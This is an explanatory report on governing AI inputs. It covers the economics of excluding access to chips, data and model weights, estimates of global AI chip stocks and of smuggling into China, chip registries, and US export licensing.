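# Chips, training data and model weights: which inputs to AI can be owned, counted and controlled

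## What makes an input to AI governable?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers called model weights. Developers produce these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. During training, chips perform a vast amount of arithmetic on large amounts of data, following methods that skilled people devised. Governments that want to influence who builds advanced AI, and on what terms, have tried to do so through these inputs. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, courts hear claims over training data, and policymakers argue about whether developers should publish their weights or keep them private.

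How far such rules can work depends on basic properties of the inputs. Ten thousand chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, while training data and model weights are files stored on disks, and anyone who has a file can copy it.

### How developers make and run a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Skilled people are also an input, since someone has to produce the other three and run the training.

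A language model's algorithms, which in practice means source code, set how many weights the network has, how they connect and how training will change them. The weights start out more or less random. The chips run text through the network to guess the next word, and the training code measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of words, the guesses are good. Developers usually then adjust the model further in a shorter, cheaper phase, for instance using chosen examples or human ratings of its answers.

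This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP for every weight and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, multiplied together. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models), peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real run might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 475 years, and ten thousand chips about two and a half weeks. Lawmakers use the same unit. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points to the European Union's AI Act, which places additional requirements on general-purpose models whose training took more than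 10²⁵ operations.

Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the hypothetical model's file is 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Using the model, called inference, means loading the file onto chips and feeding it inputs. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. But popular services run many copies to serve many users, and by 2024 inference already used most AI compute.

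The weights then become an input themselves. A company can build a chatbot on them, adjust them for medical or legal work, or use the model's answers as training data for another model, which is called distillation. A rule about weights, or a failure to enforce it, therefore affects everything that other people build on them.

### Rivalry, exclusion and the cost of a copy

Economists describe these differences in terms that were mostly settled in the 1950s and 1960s. A thing is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others. Paul Samuelson based his 1954 theory of public goods on goods that are not rivalrous. A thing is excludable if its holder can, at a reasonable cost, keep others from using it, a test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits to Richard Musgrave's work of 1959. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard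 rationale for public goods* traces the definition that combines both tests to Musgrave in 1969, although textbooks tend to cite Samuelson for both. It traces the familiar two-by-two table to a book of 1973.

That table gives four kinds of good. Food and houses are private goods, both rivalrous and excludable. National defence is neither, so it is a public good. Fish stocks are rivalrous, but it is hard to exclude people from them. A cinema can easily exclude people from a film, which is not rivalrous until the seats run out.

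An AI chip is a private good, like a house. It performs a finite number of operations a second, and while one customer is using them, another cannot. Model weights are like a film for as long as the developer keeps the file to itself, because many people can use them at once but the developer can still shut people out. Once the file is on the open internet, the weights become closer to a public good like national defence, because it is hard to stop anyone from using them. The same is true of a collection of training data.

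An object's excludability can change. Radio broadcasts were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about cars, which are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. If locks became expensive, or the police stopped pursuing thieves, the same car would be much less excludable. The encyclopedia also separates an idea from its physical form. Anyone may use the idea of a steam engine, but a particular steam engine has an owner and a location. Likewise, the numbers that make up a set of weights are non-rivalrous, although the disk that holds them is an ordinary rivalrous object.

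In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow observed that the owner of information cannot simply sell it on the open market without special legal protection, because any one buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so end the seller's monopoly. Legal protection only partly helps, because it is hard to say where one item of information stops and a similar one begins, employees carry knowledge from firm to firm, and using information productively tends to reveal some of it. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

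Arrow concluded that without legal protection, the original possessor of information can keep an effective monopoly only by using it himself. He did not think much of this arrangement, partly because the possessor might be bad at exploiting the information. It has worked better for AI companies than he might have expected. Many keep their weights on servers they control and charge customers by the token for answers, so they sell the use of the information without handing it over. Customers can try the service cheaply, which helps them judge its value before they buy more. But as Arrow remarked, productive use still reveals some of the information. Each answer shows a little of what the model can do, and distillation uses those answers to train another model.

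This reasoning does not make exclusion desirable in itself. Arrow wrote that once information exists and costs nothing to transmit, the efficient policy is to give it to everyone, and from that standpoint it is an advantage that information is hard to restrict. A rule that keeps weights or data from spreading gives up some of the benefit of sharing them, so its defenders have to show that it prevents a larger harm.

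### A right, a possession and a condition

A regulator needs information about an input as well as the power to forbid it. An input is detectable if an outsider can find out that it exists or is in use. It is countable if an outsider can state how much of it someone holds, in agreed units, and check the figure. An input can easily have one property without the other. Anyone who opens a crate of smuggled chips can count them, but the crate may escape notice for years. A public website is easy to find, but its value as training data is hard to quantify.

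Ownership is also different from control. Ownership is a legal right to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. Control is the practical ability to decide who uses the thing and how, with or without ownership. If a laptop is stolen, the thief controls it, and the owner cannot get to her files even though she still legally owns it.

Whoever physically possesses a chip mostly controls it. Sastry and colleagues explain that users send a chip instructions over a network that its possessor configures, so the possessor can cut them off. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can close their accounts. Hackers who break into a data centre to use its computing power also lose that power once the operator notices and removes them.

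A condition on later use differs from both title and possession. For example, a government may permit a chip sale provided that the buyer does not pass the chip to a third country, even though the government neither owns nor holds the chip. The condition remains legally valid after the sale, but it has practical force only if somebody notices a breach and can respond by fining the buyer, stopping future sales or seizing the goods. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues also discussed mechanisms inside the hardware that would let an outside party limit a chip remotely, which would separate control from possession by design. They presented these as ideas that needed further research.

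The gap between a condition and its enforcement is wider for information. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the copy problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Once a holder shares information, the recipient controls its use and faces no further technical barrier to misuse, though the law or public opinion may punish it afterwards. A hacker who has downloaded a model's weights still has them after the operator closes the breach and changes every password.

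Trask and colleagues describe two related difficulties. The first is bundling, which makes it hard to prove one fact without revealing others. A driver who shows a licence to prove her age, for example, also reveals her address. The second is oversight, because an inspector who must see sensitive information to check it could also misuse it. This is a minor worry for chips, since an inspector can count servers without taking any, but an inspector with full access to a set of weights could leave with a working model. Trask and colleagues are hopeful about cryptographic methods that let one party compute on data it cannot read. They concede, however, that the copy problem can never truly be solved, and in 2020 the most general of these methods required heavy extra computation.

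### How the inputs compare

Sastry and colleagues combine much of this in a rating of four inputs and one output. Their "quantifiability" is the same as countability, and they add supply chain concentration, meaning how few firms the supply of each item depends on.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
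| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and the sections below test them. Compute rates well on detectability because large clusters use so much power. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips can also be counted, and they have measurable specifications, such as operations per second and memory. Algorithms rate poorly because they are ideas, which are hard to control. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to quantify (citation counts favour older researchers, among other faults), and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may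 do to control it. A trained model rates low on detectability because a single copy runs on relatively little hardware, and high on concentration because only some tens of organisations work at the frontier.

According to the paper's text, a holder of data or a trained model can keep it private before publication, but after publication it is difficult to control at all. The table's "medium" entries for the excludability of data and trained models obscure this difference, because there is little between the two conditions. A rule designed for a moderate degree of control would fit neither of them.

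The "high" rating for the quantifiability of compute also covers two different quantities. One is capacity, the chips that someone has and what they could do. The other is use, the operations that went into a particular model, and the paper acknowledges that methods for measuring it are not fully standardised. A regulator could know a developer's capacity exactly and have no idea how much compute went into a given model. Similarly, a regulator who has located a data centre would still need somebody to monitor and report on its workloads to learn what runs inside it.

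Compute's ratings in the table apply to large quantities of data-centre chips, not to every processor that can run a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which Heim, Anderljung and two colleagues summarise a paper they co-wrote, gives the example of AlphaFold 2. That model predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, yet it took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A dangerous model trained with so little compute would be hard to catch by watching for large clusters. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires. New suppliers could make the market less concentrated, which would change the concentration row of the table even if the chips stayed the same.

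Several of the paper's nineteen authors, who did the rating, worked at OpenAI, a company with an obvious interest in how governments regulate its inputs. Heim and colleagues themselves call suspicion about this healthy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for controlling chips, makes a more technical criticism. It finds that policy proposals still rely on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that they assume the controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. This criticism seems fair, because although somebody can withhold a chip, which is a physical object, a particular agency may not be able to find it three resales later.

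### Getting a server back, and getting a file back

Suppose a firm sells a customer a server with eight AI chips and wants it back a year later. The customer took possession on delivery, so only the customer can now switch the server off. If the customer paid in full and the sale had no conditions, ownership passed too, and the seller can only offer to buy the server back. But if the contract kept ownership with the seller until the last instalment and the customer stopped paying, the seller has a claim, and a court might order the customer to return the server or pay money instead.

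At this point the seller has a physical advantage, because there is only one server. If the customer has passed it on, the customer no longer has it, and the seller has to find only one object in one place. If the seller or an officer of the court reaches the server, they can carry it away, and anyone can check that the seller now has eight more chips and the customer eight fewer. But they may never reach it. The server may be in a country whose courts will not act, or in a warehouse that nobody knows about. Recovery would not undo past use either. If the customer trained a model on the server and saved the weights elsewhere, the customer keeps the model.

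Now suppose that a firm sends a partner a file of weights for a joint project, and the partnership ends. The firm still has the file, but it wants the partner to stop having a copy that works just as well. By then the partner will have backups, and its engineers may have put the file on several machines, adjusted a version for a particular task, or sent it to a contractor. The partner could delete every copy it knows of, in good faith, and miss one. A seller can check by counting that a server has been returned, but the firm has no such way to check that no copies of the file remain.

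The firm may still have an excellent legal position. A contract can require deletion, and a court may be able to order it, forbid further use or award damages. But these remedies work only against people whom the firm can identify and a court can reach. They are much more useful against a large company with assets and a reputation to lose than against a stranger who downloaded a leaked copy, never signed the contract and may never be identified. The outcome for the file therefore depends heavily on who received it and how far it spread, whereas the seller of the server mainly needs to know where the server is.

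Both firms could have avoided the problem by not handing anything over. The first could have kept the server in its own data centre and rented out time on it, and the second could have run the model on its own machines and sent the partner only the answers. Either could then have ended the arrangement immediately by closing an account. The partner might well refuse these terms because it would have to send confidential data to the other firm's machines and trust that nobody there kept a copy.

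## Can AI chips be found and counted?

The seller in the last example could recover a server only by finding it. A government that restricts AI chips has the same problem with millions of chips, and usually starts with less information. Sastry and colleagues rated computing power "high" on both detectability and countability. Several groups have since tried to count the world's AI chips, and their results support that rating for chips sold legally, but it looks far too high for smuggled ones.

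### Units

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much. According to *AI chips*, a set of databases and analyses from the research institute Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it supplies to Google, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65 per cent more chips than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

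Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), usually by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's. Broadcom's shipment came to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article that tries to count every chip available to Chinese firms, uses the same scale. It rates Nvidia's A100, from 2020, at about 0.32 H100e and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, at 0.15.

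The export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, compared with roughly 2,400 for the H20. At 8 bits, the H100 performs twice as many operations a second, which gives the same TPP. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

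Both units measure arithmetic and ignore memory, which matters a lot for inference. The H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models, despite its score of 0.15. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. H100e is a reasonable unit for a regulator who worries about training, but it could badly mislead one who wants to know how many AI agents a country can run.

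To get from chips to training compute, multiply four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A count of a developer's chips gives the most they could have trained in a given time. The calculation depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) it performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU's extra requirements begin, would take about 3,250 H100s over the same period. It would take half as many over 180 days, or about 4,300 over 90 days if utilisation fell to 30 per cent.

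### Counting at the factory

Very few firms design AI chips and even fewer can make them, so an outsider who knew what a handful of companies had shipped would know most of the world's supply. When Epoch AI published its sales database in January 2026, it covered chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures and packages most of Nvidia's chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the shortage will keep Huawei's output of AI compute below 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

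Those companies seldom publish the number of chips they sell, so analysts estimate it from revenue. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue among chip types, then divides each part by an estimated price to get the number sold. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so the split depends partly on what its executives say when they present earnings, and Epoch AI rounds sales of minor models down to zero. Errors in the estimated prices lead to errors in the count. If a company earned a hypothetical $30 billion from chips, an average price of $30,000 would mean a million chips, while $25,000 would mean 1.2 million.

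Epoch AI published a first total of more than 15 million H100e with *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Those chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power. By the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk quoted an Epoch AI total of 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. At that pace, any total is soon out of date. Broadcom's shipments in one quarter of 2026 equalled a tenth of the 20 million.

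These totals also include chips that no longer work, because they are based on chips sold. ChinaTalk acknowledges that its tally does not subtract burnt-out chips.

### Owners, customs officers and electricity meters

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The underlying database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, relies on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates, and tracks ownership rather than use. The data centre Colossus 1, for example, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

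Counts of chips by owner can also contain simple accounting errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. An error of that size is tolerable in a world total, but it is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power that smugglers have taken into China.

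Customs records give only a rough picture of where AI chips have gone. An explorer that Epoch AI built from these records in October 2026 indicates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. But international product codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to the trade-data site World Trade Atlas. Declarations may also be false. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 servers full of AI chips that had been declared as computer parts.

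One way to count chips is to include only those that a document names explicitly. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) did this, and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some of the most valuable shipments had suspiciously round prices and no recorded weight or freight cost.

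Comparing trade records from both ends of a route gives a much larger number. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI, which published the comparison in September 2026, calls the gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That caution is right, because two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons. Importers' figures usually include freight and insurance, and may credit goods to the country that made them rather than the one that shipped them. But freight can't explain a sixfold gap, and Malaysia's figure would be the lower one if exporters were hiding goods from Malaysia because they were breaking its rules.

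Large data centres are hard to hide. An analyst can use satellite images to measure the buildings and count the cooling units, then estimate how much heat the site can shed, which limits the power its chips can draw. Outsiders can assess big sites even in China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But lists of individual sites miss most of the world's computing capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) put the coverage of Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers at 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 per cent to China, but the dataset includes only the systems its compilers could identify.

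Estimating the number of chips from power use adds another error. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, so ten megawatts could power about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. Since a B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, the same power use could mean 14,000 H100e or 25,000. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that chips do not always draw their rated power, other equipment in the building uses electricity too, and imported chips may wait a long time before anyone switches them on.

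### Estimating the smuggled stock

Smuggled chips are missing from owners' accounts and customs records because people deliberately hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number from two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence comes mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, and covers chips leaving legitimate channels outside China. Resale evidence covers the market inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal and vendors can look for customers fairly openly. A smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree.

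Epoch AI collected a dozen alleged cases of chip diversion to China from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two of them, concerning the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of that. Epoch AI reduced the total because courts have yet to test many of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

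The detection rate used to scale up from known cases affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It assumed a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is plausible, but the estimate still relies on rates for other crimes. The report gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate in its main text, but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The true total would be ten times the known total if the rate were 10 per cent, but only a quarter larger if it were 80 per cent.

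For resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each might sell in a year. The *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumed that each vendor sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for April to July 2025, when a US ban on the H20 had made smuggled chips more attractive. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI scaled this total up too.

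Nearly all of these inputs are guesses with a range, and Epoch AI combined them in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its range and calculates the total. This produces a spread of possible totals. The diversion side gave a median of 530,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale side gave a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of draws, giving more weight to diversion, and got a median of 660,000 with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

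The top of the combined range is a little over five times the bottom, compared with nine times for diversion alone and ten times for resale. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two estimates narrows the range by itself. A high draw from one estimate will often be paired with a low draw from the other, so the extremes cancel out. This narrowing is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but here they are probably related, because both estimates depend on what journalists happened to uncover and some of the same chips appear in both. The real uncertainty may well be wider than the published range.

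The Malaysian customs gap comes from a different kind of record and can be used to check the bottom of the range, but not the top. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, $3.2 billion would buy very roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. If the gap consists of smuggled chips, this one route accounts for about half of the 290,000 at the bottom of the range, so a total far below 290,000 is hard to believe.

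Other estimates use different units and periods. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts chips and covers only 2024. Its median is 140,000 chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is close, at 169,000 chips. The gap is wider in H100e, at 103,000 for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were old A100s. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, which raised the computing power in that estimate by more than a third.

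The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI modelled much of its resale calculation on CNAS's work, and ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. After news of the Supermicro indictment broke, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China in recent years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis gave no number of chips. Tom's Hardware assumed that the figure was the rated power of the chips alone, and calculated that it would equal 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or about 2.1 million if all were H200s. The B200s would be 3.75 million H100e, but the H200s would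 be only about 2.1 million, because an H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it could mean only about 1.2 million H100e. All of these conversions are in the upper part of Epoch AI's range or above it, but SemiAnalysis may have included shipments from 2026, which Epoch AI left out.

*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 export-controlled chips through monitoring software that was reachable from outside the network. Lava knew the model and number of the chips but could not work out where they were. In response, an Nvidia spokesperson disputed that diversion is widespread, putting it at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". A figure from court cases leaves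 out undetected diversion, which is the quantity in dispute, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in a low figure.

### How countable is that?

ChinaTalk gives separate ranges for each way in which Chinese firms get computing power, and the ranges differ enormously in width.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
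| Chips made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 7.0 |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 |

Legally purchased chips can be counted, because the sellers are public companies and outsiders can check estimates against their filings. For Chinese-made chips, much of the doubt is about how many H100e a Huawei chip is worth. Smuggled chips include the same Nvidia models that other countries buy openly, but they are harder to count because no seller or owner has a reason to report them.

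A fivefold range is precise enough for some questions but not for others. The two ends of Epoch AI's estimate are 1.3 million H100e apart. That is only about 6 per cent of the world stock, and not much worse than the mistake over Oracle, but it is a very large gap for American policy towards China. At the bottom of the range, smuggling is a secondary source of chips for China, and most of it has already led to an indictment or an investigation. At the top, smuggled chips make up most of China's AI compute. The estimate is no help for a rule about individual training runs, since 1.3 million H100e could support about 400 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same time.

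### Registering the chips

Satellite images and electricity meters work best on large sites, but a developer may not need a large site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that advances in distributed training could let developers do frontier-scale training across scattered hardware, and that regulators will have to design their rules to catch this. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and cluster thresholds that include memory as well as compute. Most of these work regardless of the size of the building, because an employee may know what the company is training and chip purchases leave invoices wherever the chips are installed.

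The simplest way to track chips is a registry that records the serial number, owner and location of every controlled chip and is updated at each sale. The first entry for each chip is easy to obtain because supply is so concentrated that a few companies could provide nearly all of these entries, but later entries depend on the owners. CNAS proposed in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner.

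An inspector could then compare the registry with the chips in the building. The suspicions about Megaspeed come from a similar comparison. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and under Epoch AI's model anywhere from none to all of the missing chips could have gone to China. But an investigator can ask about a specific number of missing chips, which would not be possible with only an estimate of the whole market. Labels alone would be a weak basis for such a check because they can be moved, as prosecutors allege the defendants in the Supermicro case did to deceive auditors.

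Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects but is a long way from having a registry. By March 2025 the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits to export or trans-ship high-performance American AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Yet on 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for the names so that officials can create the records, The Straits Times reports in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

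Johari had set out a plan for a disclosure law on 12 November. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies planning data centres would have to state who operates them, where they are and how many GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they bring into the country. They would also report their electricity consumption, which would help the government check the chip numbers, though it can't give an exact count. If a site had imported 10,000 chips but drew only enough power for 2,000, the government would have reason to ask where the rest were. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity that they reserve and do not use, which would make it more expensive to pretend that missing chips are about to arrive.

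Much of the plan's value depends on details Johari has not settled. He did not specify whether operators would have to declare models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites, according to Tom's Hardware. Without either, a company could truthfully declare its imports and then send the chips abroad, and the declaration would still look correct. The requirement would cover only GPUs under US export controls, and the government does not expect to introduce its data centre bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted there, also raises a difficulty with colocation operators, who rent out space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. They can let an inspector into the building but may not know who is using the chips.

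## Who controls a chip after it is sold?

Whoever possesses a chip mostly controls it. But sellers and governments try to keep some influence after the sale, mainly by attaching legal conditions and threatening to cut off later supplies. Engineers have also proposed building controls into chips, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some customers to run software that reports where their chips are.

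### From the factory to the user

Consider an Nvidia chip that ends up in a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia designs it and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. Nvidia sells it to a server builder such as Supermicro, an American company, which typically installs it in a server with seven others. The builder sells the server, directly or through a distributor, to a cloud company, which rents out its computing power to an AI developer. Contracts vary, but the usual position at each step is roughly this:

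| Step | Owner | Possessor | Who can stop the chip's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC, then Nvidia | TSMC and packaging firms | Nvidia, by refusing to sell it |
| Server building | Server builder | Server builder | Server builder, by refusing to sell it |
| Distribution | Distributor | Distributor or freight company | Distributor, or customs officers at a border |
| Data centre | Cloud company, though a lender may have a claim | Cloud company, perhaps in a landlord's building | Cloud company, landlord or local authorities |
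| Use | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company (the developer can stop only its own work) |

Nvidia has much less influence over a chip after the first sale. It can still refuse to sell the customer more chips, or withhold parts and repairs. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told members of Congress in May 2025 that nobody would risk smuggling because they would lose those services, according to a *New York Times* investigation republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Losing them would matter to a buyer, but a server can run for a long time before it needs a repair, and a buyer with no legal way to get the chips may think the risk worth taking.

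### How a licence follows a chip

An ordinary sale gives the buyer the right to resell. An export licence restricts that right without changing who owns the chip. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stating what it wants to ship, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. It also claims this authority over many chips that have never been in the United States but were made with American technology or equipment.

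The licence requirement can apply again each time the chip is re-exported or transferred within a country. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use without crossing a border. A Malaysian cloud company that owns a server outright may therefore need American permission to sell it to a firm in China, or even within Malaysia, although neither party is American. BIS puts foreign companies that it considers a risk on the Entity List, and a BIS rule in the Federal Register describes licence requirements for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers whenever a listed company is a party.

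The threat of prosecution, a fine or a halt to future shipments matters much more to a large cloud company that needs new chips every year than to a shell company set up for one shipment. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a pattern in which a firm in a third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the firm disappears.

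American officials also depend on the government of the country where the chips are, which may have no law against breaking an American licence. In February 2025, Singaporean police arrested three men over Nvidia equipment that had gone to Malaysia and possibly on to China. They accused the men of fraud by false representation, which they could do because someone had allegedly lied to a supplier.

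In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to five countries, instead of relying on catching resales there one by one. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists the countries as Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and reports that BIS considers them to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The same rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies.

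This approach also burdens honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported extra safeguards but worried about vilifying a whole region.

### Washington's limits and Beijing's

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, using thresholds for a chip's computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for Chinese customers. In October 2023, BIS restricted those versions too, using thresholds based on total processing performance, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below them.

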